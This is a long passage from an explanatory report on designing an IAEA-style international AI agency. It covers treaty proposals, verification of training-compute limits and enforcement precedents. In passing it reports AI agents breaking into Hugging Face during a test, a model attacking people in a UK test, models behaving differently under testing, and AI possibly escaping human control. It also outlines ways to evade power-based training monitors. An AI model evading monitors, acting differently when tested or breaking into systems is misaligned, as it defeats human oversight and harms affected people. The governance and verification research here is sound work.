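| What members receive | Reactor technology, nuclear medicine, training | Computing time, access to models, help with testing |
| Who hears of a breach | The Board, then the Security Council | A similar board, then perhaps the Security Council |

Like plutonium, a chip can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors can keep track of it. An inspector can take the number of chips a company had in January, add those it bought, subtract those it sold or scrapped, and check the total against a count in December. This doesn't work for a finished model, which is a computer file. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so a count wouldn't reveal the theft.

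An agency could work out its detection time in the same spirit. If the agreed size were the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a run would keep about 53,000 Nvidia A100 chips busy for a week, as in the earlier example. A hidden group of *n* such chips would then need

53,000 ÷ *n* weeks

to finish the run. With 10,000 chips that is a little over five weeks, so inspectors would have to come about once a month. With 1,000 chips it is a year. Faster chips shorten all of these intervals, and the sum takes for granted that inspectors know which building to visit, which is a harder problem.

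The weakest part of the scheme is the size of the forbidden training run, because the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is based on the physics of an explosion, and although some physicists have long argued that it is too high, the amount needed for a bomb does not keep falling. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit, perhaps against the wishes of members whose companies were just below it. The nuclear precedent offers some help, because the IAEA could change its figure without asking every country to ratify a new treaty. The figure appears in neither the agency's statute nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

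### Chesterman's red lines

Chesterman makes the fullest legal argument for copying the IAEA. He calls his hypothetical body the International Artificial Intelligence Agency and wants it to have a limited role, because he considers comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable". He thinks industry bodies can write most technical standards, since they work faster than legislatures, and states can do most of the enforcing. He reserves the agency for a few global red lines for states and companies. The most obvious candidates are weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain.

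Scientists have sometimes drawn such lines for themselves. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to put off certain dangerous gene-splicing experiments until they could guarantee containment. Chesterman doubts that AI researchers could do the same. Almost all the biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the field's leaders could attend one conference. AI developers are far more numerous and compete with each other, so a voluntary ban would be hard even to monitor.

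He also suggests a less obvious red line, which is that any AI system's conduct should be traceable to somebody with a presence in at least one state. This would fill a gap in international law. A state is responsible for an AI system that its own agencies or contractors use while exercising governmental authority, even if the system goes beyond its instructions. It isn't directly responsible for what a private company's system does, but it must take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't harm other countries, and warn those that may be affected. If nobody can tell where a system came from, no state has even these duties. Treaties can demand more. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage on the ground from any space object launched from its territory, whether or not anybody was at fault.

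Countries would get technology in exchange for respecting the red lines. In an extract from his book *We, the Robots?*, published by Cosmos, Chesterman imagines the United States, China and other capable countries sharing some of their AI with the rest of the world. In return, the recipients would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons and to guard against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

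Chesterman admits that enforcement would be weak. He accepts this because fewer states would adopt stricter laws or join stronger institutions. He also observes that global action is easiest when the goal is narrow and shared, and contrasts the success of the ozone treaties with the struggle over climate change. By that standard, his two main red lines face different problems. Hardly anybody wants AI that escapes all control, but inspectors would still need a test for "uncontainable", and there is no measurable threshold for it like the eight kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. Autonomous weapons are easier to define, but the armies that would have to give them up want them.

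### OpenAI's inspectors

In May 2023 Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for projects above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed their models, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this practical. Companies could start by voluntarily following the likely rules, and individual countries could then put them into law. The agency would not cover smaller models, and it would leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

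OpenAI's proposal borrows a different half of the IAEA than Chesterman's plan does. It takes the inspectors and gives them more power than the IAEA's have. The IAEA can report a reactor's owner, but it cannot order a country to switch the reactor off. The proposal lacks a bargain, however. It offers nothing in particular to countries without a superintelligence project, and it gives countries with one no reason to accept inspection except fear of what might happen otherwise. That fear may be enough, but in 1946 states were very afraid of nuclear weapons and still rejected the plan that offered only control.

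### Three calls in September 2026

The comparison with nuclear weapons returned to the UN in September 2026, but the people who made it wanted different things.

On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, said that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. The AFP interview ran in English as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) and in Lithuanian as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She thought the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a danger alongside nuclear weapons, and she wanted the United States and China to reach an understanding about the technology. Such an understanding would be closer to arms control between two powers than to an agency that inspects everybody, and it would not require a new institution.

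A day later, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* in Time (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). They cite infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons as global risks that governments have managed before. Robinson had taken a similar position earlier as a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that has called for a new global system for governing AI, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. Like the nuclear bargain, the group's proposal combines strict safety protocols with a share of the benefits for poorer countries. The group argues that no existing agency has the mandate and expertise to do the work. After the 2024 Seoul summit produced only voluntary commitments, Robinson repeated the demand for an international AI safety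 body in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He was asking for less than he proposed in 2023, because countries could adopt common standards and check one another's compliance through their own national institutes, without international inspectors.

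Altman's speech to the Council was stricter than any nuclear rule in one respect. He said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. The principle is hard to fault but difficult to apply as a limit, because no inspector can confirm a risk of zero. In the earlier example, even 30,000 clean tests left room for a failure rate of one in 10,000. Some person or body would still have to decide when a case was strong enough, and would in effect be setting the threshold.

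### Does the technology have to match?

Afina and Lewis (2023), two specialists in nuclear policy, reject the whole comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. They consider the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, but argue that the agency succeeded for reasons that do not apply to AI.

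One reason was fear of a danger that everybody could see. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and scientists could estimate how many it would take to make the planet uninhabitable (fewer than 100, on the calculations that Afina and Lewis cite). In 2023, Afina and Lewis found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and they worried that talk of extinction was distracting from harms AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. This part of their argument has aged the most, because the danger is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test, and in the same month a model in a British government test attacked real people. Neither incident was a catastrophe.

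Afina and Lewis's technical objection has held up better. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and leave traces so distinctive that a routine inspection can expose secret work. AI is mostly software with thousands of ordinary uses, and developers design it for mass use. Once a developer has published a model openly, it can no longer be contained. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work. They prefer staged approval of products, as with new medicines, and an international body that gathers evidence.

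Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that digital technology is physical too. Computation takes space and energy, data centres need guarding much as nuclear plants do, and American export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. This seems right about training a frontier model, and Afina and Lewis themselves accept that training can require supercomputers. But it does little to answer their objection when a model already exists. An agency could watch every large data centre and still be unable to contain a dangerous model once somebody had posted it online, so most of its work would have to come before release.

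Backovsky and Bryson think the technical differences matter less than what makes the IAEA effective. They attribute its success to a central staff that is well insulated from politics, can audit both public and private sites, and has first-rate laboratories. In 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States in front of the Security Council about whether Iraq had a weapons programme. He could do so because his inspectors had been to Iraq and because he did not work for any of the governments represented there.

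For contrast, they point to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that started work in 2020 and for which Bryson was a nominated expert. At the Trump administration's insistence, its terms of reference barred it from developing high-level norms or policy. Its steering committee took this to mean that the experts should not study the governance of AI at all. The experts chose their own projects and wrote reports, mostly out of contact with the governments they were supposed to advise. An AI agency with excellent scientists could end up in the same position if its members kept the scientists' work out of their decisions.

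The bargain could also work for AI, as long as some countries have something others want and can attach conditions to it. A government would be unlikely to accept inspectors in return for ordinary AI services, which anybody with a bank card can buy. But large amounts of computing time are scarcer, as is the chance to examine unreleased models, which Bello noted most governments lack.

Sharing AI might be safer than sharing reactors. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and by then Canada could not take the reactor back. A supplier that runs an AI model on its own servers would have more leverage, because it could cut off another country's access within hours. But that country may see little benefit in access that can be withdrawn.

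### The countries that kept their bombs

The nuclear bargain worked best on countries that did not have the weapon yet. It was meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they have spread slowly since. Three countries had them when the IAEA opened and nine have them today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 would have them by 1975. The agency is not the only reason, since many governments chose not to build a bomb. Backovsky and Bryson also mention the argument that American efforts to contain the technology did more than international cooperation.

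The IAEA did not disarm the states that already had nuclear weapons. It inspects the five recognised nuclear states only at sites they volunteer, and it has no authority over their weapons. An AI treaty on the same lines would let the United States and China exempt their own most advanced laboratories while inspectors visited everyone else's.

Concentrating on everybody outside the leading group makes sense if the worry is that terrorists or small states will get hold of a dangerous model. The Security Council heard a different worry in September. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that AI, managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and that the meeting took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. A system like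 that would most likely come from one of the leading laboratories, which a nuclear-style treaty would leave alone. Chesterman's extract in Cosmos leaves open whether the countries that share their technology would also have to make the promise they ask of others.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, is a better precedent on this point. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members, and it required the United States and Russia to destroy their declared stockpiles. But both countries already saw little military use for those weapons, whereas the American and Chinese governments do not see AI that way.

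### Twelve years after Hiroshima

The IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and it was still far from complete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the bombing, and the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol 52 years after it. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimated, training compute would increase almost 17 million-fold in twelve years. This suggests that the nuclear timetable would be much too slow for AI, though the calculation is not a forecast.

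Backovsky and Bryson agree that the world cannot wait twelve years. They think the United States should lead, as it did under Eisenhower, because they consider its strength in AI comparable to its early dominance in nuclear technology. They see regulation as its weak point, so they suggest that it work with those moving faster, certainly the European Union and possibly China. BNN Bloomberg reported that by September 2026 the two leading AI powers were still divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails at all.

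In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). States could conceivably write such rules in a year, but the IAEA took decades to build a corps of inspectors that rival governments trusted, even though Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what nuclear weapons could do.

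## Could inspectors detect a breach, and what would happen next?

If governments agreed on a limit for training runs and hired inspectors, a company or country could still try to cheat in four ways, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND think tank (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It could lie about what it trained, describe a run honestly and hope nobody noticed that the run broke a rule, run a secret job in a data centre the inspectors knew about, or hide a whole data centre from them. A sensible cheat would choose the method least likely to fail, so excellent cameras in every declared data centre do little good if a country can easily build another one in secret.

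### What inspectors could see

| What they want to check | How they could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, visits | Small or disguised sites |
| Power use | Meters on site, electricity records | Training disguised as other work |
| Training records | Rerunning parts of the training | Forged records |
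| Finished models | Safety tests | Models that behave differently in tests, or that nobody hands over |
| Algorithms | Interviews with researchers | An idea that a few people keep to themselves |
| Copied models | Whistleblowers, intelligence | A file on almost any large disk |
| Training spread over many small sites | Sales records, whistleblowers | Sites too small to attract attention |

Inspectors have the best chance of detecting things that are large, expensive and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre weaken as its size decreases. The table below combines its findings with training-time estimates from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.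 The table gives sizes in H100s, Nvidia chips about three times as fast as the A100s in the earlier examples.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What somebody outside might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Large transmission lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers beside an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
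| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably nothing |

Data centres seem to become detectable at around 10,000 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it. They admit that this is a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, the sites in the study were not disguised. If a country did disguise a data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

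A site of 1,000 chips is therefore hard to spot, and it could finish a run that the draft treaty forbids in 12 days.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could track chips instead of searching for buildings. Each country would register the chips it already had. Manufacturers would report the serial number of every new one, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

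Random checks work well here because they are cheap. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them to a hidden site. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is missing is only one in 1,000, but if inspectors check 3,000 chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

If inspectors find a chip missing, its owner will probably say that it broke and was thrown away. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as a working one until an official had watched somebody destroy it.

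The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the data centres for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

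If new chips were tracked perfectly, inspectors would have to find the old ones only once. Any that stayed hidden would also lose value, since AI chips typically last only a few years.

### Checking a declared training run

After locating the chips, inspectors still have to find out how those chips are being used. A check on a declared run could have four steps.

1. The operator declares its code, its data and the compute it expects to use, and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training.
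2. Inspectors choose a few of those intervals at random and repeat the training between one saved copy and the next. If the declaration is true, they should end up with nearly the same model.
3. They add up the compute in all the declared work and compare it with what the site could have done in that time.
4. They test the finished model for whatever the rules require.

Few companies would hand their most valuable model to foreign inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the training in a room that both sides control. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the operator would guard the door and let little more than a verdict leave the room.

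A repeated training run will seldom match the original exactly, because large training systems are hard to make repeatable down to the last digit, as *OVIG* (2026) notes. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, and a forger might exploit that tolerance to pass off a run that never happened. Cryptographic proofs could give a much firmer guarantee, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

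To illustrate the compute calculation in the third step, suppose a site has 10,000 H100s working at half their top speed. In 30 days they can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the operator declares a run of 1.5 × 10^25, the remaining 1.1 × 10^25 is unexplained, which is enough for a second run above the EU's threshold. Either many of the chips were idle or somebody used them for something else, and inspectors should be able to tell which from the electricity meter.

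But if the inspectors' estimate is wrong by even 5%, the error is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which could hide a whole training run that the draft treaty forbids. Baker and colleagues think outside measurements of this kind suit agreements that can tolerate a fair amount of undeclared computing. A ban that allows no exceptions needs a more precise method.

Recent experiments in detecting AI training from power readings are encouraging. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips finish a step, exchange results and begin the next step together, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm using a single meter for the whole site. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding training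 that were tested, only varying the amount of work in each step wildly was effective. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs when it had a full day of readings. In small trials, this method also required roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor on real hardware, using a sensor clipped around the power supply. After learning what permitted work looked like, the monitor caught all 188 attempts to hide training between declared jobs, usually within about three seconds. An operator could defeat it by secretly training a model while the monitor was learning, because it would then treat training as normal. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 monitors would produce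 about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating the rate.

These results answer part of an earlier criticism. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody had systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Kimpson and colleagues have now begun such tests, though only in simulation and at small scale.

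Other devices could record what the chips send to each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the operator's declarations. Chips could also keep their own logs, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features would stop a determined government from tampering with them. They mention a graduate student who hacked an Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020. Replacing just four million AI chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion.

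Most of this equipment is still at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can enter the building, count the chips and watch somebody switch them off does not need advanced sensors. With this approach, governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in some of their most sensitive buildings.

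### Ten visits to 100 data centres

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so it matters how they choose where to go. Imagine a country with 100 declared data centres, two of which are breaking the rules. Inspectors visit ten at random and recognise any breach they see. The chance that they miss the first offender is 90/100. If they do, the chance that they also miss the second is 89/99. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

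1 − (90/100 × 89/99) ≈ 19%

To raise it to 90%, they would have to visit 69 of the 100 sites. Few governments would pay for that, so inspectors need a way to decide which sites to visit first. The figures below are invented, but they show how much difference this could make.

| What else the inspectors know | Chance that ten visits find a breach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Chip records clear 60 innocent sites | 44% |
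| Intelligence narrows the search to 20 sites, and is always right | 76% |
| The same intelligence is right four times out of five, and otherwise useless | 61% |
| Nothing, and they recognise only half the breaches they see | 10% |

With the chip records, inspectors would need 27 visits instead of 69 for a 90% chance of finding a breach. The last row shows the risk of relying on the sensors described in the previous section. If inspectors recognise only half the breaches at the sites they visit, visiting all 100 sites would give them only a 75% chance of finding one.

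Whistleblowers could expose a breach more reliably than any of these methods. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors. If that many people knew about a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. But a government hiding a project would choose loyal people and keep the team small. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, even if each is still 1% likely to report it. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken a method that is otherwise cheap and ready to use.

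The example assumes that the offending sites are on the inspectors' list. Random visits to declared data centres will never find an undeclared one. To find undeclared sites, inspectors depend on evidence from satellites, missing chips, informants and spies. The nuclear and chemical agencies have often depended on outsiders too.

### Iran, Syria and Russia

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with three countries accused of breaking the rules.

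Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Iranian whistleblowers discovered it, not IAEA inspectors, and in 2002 an exiled opposition group made the enrichment plant at Natanz public. Inspectors then went in and confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council in early 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the group's disclosure.

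The sanctions led to negotiations, and under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States pulled out in 2018 anyway, because the Trump administration thought the deal gave Iran too much in return for too little. The deal then became much less effective. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

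Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later, the organisation's members suspended some of Syria's rights within it. Stronger penalties required action by the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and had a veto.

The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. But the OPCW had not opened an official investigation by November 2024, when Wasil wrote. It can send a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice if one member accuses another, but no member asked for one in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty.

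Detection was only part of the problem in these cases. The IAEA missed Iran's programme at first, and better technology might have helped. The OPCW took three years to establish responsibility for the attacks on Ltamenah, but after that the obstacle was a veto. Iran's deal broke down while the inspections were working, because one of the parties changed its mind. In Russia's case, nobody used the existing inspection power. More sensitive instruments would have made little difference to the last three failures.

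Wasil still thinks the inspectors were valuable because they gave governments evidence from a source many of them trusted. He concludes that nobody should expect constant compliance. He also thinks an AI agreement might be worth having even if it lasted only 10, 30 or 50 years, as long as researchers used the time to learn how to control advanced systems.

Countries would have much less time to argue about an AI breach. The Security Council took ten months to impose sanctions after the IAEA reported Iran, but a site with 10,000 H100s could finish the forbidden run in 28 hours. An AI agreement would probably have to specify in advance what happens while the evidence is still unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and then require the site to switch off its chips temporarily.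 If the breach proved serious, other countries could impose sanctions, stop selling chips, withdraw shared AI services or security guarantees, or stop obeying the limits themselves. The most severe responses would be cyberattacks and military strikes.

### The strictest draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everybody. Their draft treaty, the most demanding of the designs discussed here, is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

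The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the size at which the EU requires tests and reports. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

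Other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which name a limit. The ban begins at 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest, which suggests little agreement about where the danger starts.

The treaty gives countries 120 days to register every group of more than 16 chips, although its appendix expects the smallest groups to take up to two years. Authorities would start with the largest, with ten days to find groups of more than 1,000 chips and 100 days to find groups of more than 100. These deadlines fall shortly before groups of those sizes could finish a forbidden run, which would take 12 days and about 117 days respectively.

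The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. Officials would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. This may be practical, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, but it is also the part of the plan most open to abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse such powers, but argue that a company in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

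Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. That is plenty if intelligence points to a particular building, but far too few for a random search, since Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres large enough for 1,000 H100s.

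A more serious weakness is that a challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, much as Russia protected Syria. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries keep spying on each other and giving them all the data the inspectors collect, so if one refused an inspection, the other would at least know what it had refused.

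Penalties would start with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a country that was trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed the agreement. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

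Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as precedents for the use of force, but neither country had nuclear weapons when it was bombed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite UN sanctions. The threat of an air strike would be much less credible against the United States or China, the two countries most able to build what the treaty forbids. An agreement between them would have to rest mainly on each believing that breaking it would be a disaster for both. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs.

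### Few chip factories, many copies

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks the idea is nearly impossible. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes him as saying that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but that nobody has explained how to verify compliance. His reasons are similar to Afina and Lewis's: AI has too many users and uses, and it spreads quickly. He adds that advanced projects may be secret.

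The usual reply is that training the most advanced models depends on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies make the special memory the chips need. Governments could watch these few factories and, as a last resort, stop them. Nobody can build a rival in secret today, because an advanced chip factory is too large and complicated to hide. But China has a growing chip industry of its own, so controlling the supply would require cooperation from China as well as from the United States and its allies.

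The reply holds for the training of new frontier models, but not for a ban on having or using AI.

Better algorithms weaken the reply each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, an equally capable one would take about 3,300 next year, 1,100 the year after and 120 after four years. In the table of data centres above, the site would shrink from one with cooling towers to little more than one shipping container. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. An agreement could lower its limits to keep up, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to stop working first as the limits fall. Monitoring known chips and factories should remain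 practical for longer.

The draft treaty accepts that people will keep using open-weight models, which developers publish for anybody to download. It forbids only large amounts of further training on models that already exist. That may be enough while the published models are not very dangerous. If somebody published a very dangerous one, inspectors would have to monitor everything people used their chips for, not just training. Scher and colleagues think that would be much harder, and are not sure it is possible.

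## What other designs for an international AI organisation exist?

A treaty banning large training runs would achieve little unless the United States and China joined, so several scholars have designed organisations that could start with less power or fewer members and grow later. The scholars disagree mainly about what such an organisation should do first.

### An informal start

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation that would begin as little more than a forum. Governments would join without signing a binding treaty, and companies and academics would take part. It would publish non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. It would first try to get governments cooperating before each had its own AI policy, because conflicting policies are hard to withdraw without political damage.

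Erdélyi and Goldsmith borrow from political science the idea that law can be hard or soft in three respects: how precise a rule is, how binding it is, and whether a third party interprets and enforces it. A rule can be hard in one respect and soft in another. For example, a treaty may ban a weapon outright but appoint no one to check compliance.

They wanted to start with soft law mainly because of uncertainty and the need for speed. They thought it impossible in 2018 to foresee what problems AI would cause, so governments needed rules they could easily change. Governments can also agree on soft law faster, because parliaments don't have to ratify it, and a small staff can administer it. Governments tend to guard information about technologies that could change the balance of power, and an informal body lets them decide what to share.

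They expect AI to shift power between countries, which will tempt governments to cheat, so they conclude that an organisation able to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit the job better. They recommend the weaker one anyway because governments would not yet accept anything stronger. Their case therefore depends a good deal on whether governments would strengthen it later.

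They leave open whether that should happen, since some informal bodies work well as they are. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree how much capital banks should hold, has never had the power to make law, so its standards take effect when countries write them into their own rules.

The proposal changed as other organisations took up AI. In their 2020 revision of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith no longer insisted on a new body and thought that adding one could be counterproductive if an existing group could do the work. Their candidates were the OECD's new AI observatory, UNESCO's project on AI ethics, a round table in Dubai and the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD had the best record of setting standards but would have needed a way to represent non-member countries. According to Bryson, the Global Partnership's experts ended up avoiding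 governance altogether.

The revision also recommended a neutral host country and described another obstacle, which is that the people involved don't understand each other. Businesses see regulation as something the state imposes on them, and lawyers recommend rules that engineers know won't work. The journal version, *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), included regional bodies alongside national and global ones and added a simple assessment of the design options. It also considered "agency problems", which arise when people who act on others' behalf, such as regulators, pursue their own interests.

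### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much more forceful body with almost the same name, the International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards and audit countries, not companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from a country that failed the audit, and could also refuse to sell it AI chips.

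Imagine a country where a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations in a data centre of 4,000 chips.

1. *The country passes a law.* It requires licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 high-end chips. (Trager and colleagues give these two figures as examples.) This project needs all three licences.
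2. *The national regulator examines the project.* Before training starts, the company describes its data, methods and hardware. The company or an outside tester assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the training really ran on the declared chips.
3. *The international body audits the regulator.* Its auditors ask whether the law meets the common standard and whether the regulator is able to enforce it. They don't need to see the model.
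4. *The country passes or gets help.* If it passes, it can trade freely with other members. If it fails, the body can send experts. After an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to give training.
5. *Members cut off trade.* If the country still falls short, members stop buying its AI products and, under the stricter version of the plan, stop selling it chips.

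A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the international body to inspect its companies, and the country would then impose any penalties itself. Using outside inspectors might even make the inspections more credible. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to those of a lift company, because people would be less reassured by a sign saying that the building's owner had checked the lift.

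The main reason to audit countries rather than laboratories is to keep foreign inspectors from learning the leading laboratories' secrets. This protects the secrets only partly, because the people who write the standards also need to know what has been discovered in the laboratories. If a new algorithm makes training ten times more efficient, a threshold of 10^24 operations becomes ten times too high, but the country where the algorithm was discovered may not want to reveal it. It could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why. Other members would then have to trust the recommendation, and a rival might well refuse.

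Trager and colleagues have a good answer to a common weakness of treaties. Normally, when one country breaks the rules, the others need the political will to punish it, and each would rather leave that to somebody else. Under the strongest version of this plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its law banned trade with uncertified countries. Punishment would then happen unless a government acted to stop it. But governments would find this version harder to agree on, and if a few large markets left, others might follow.

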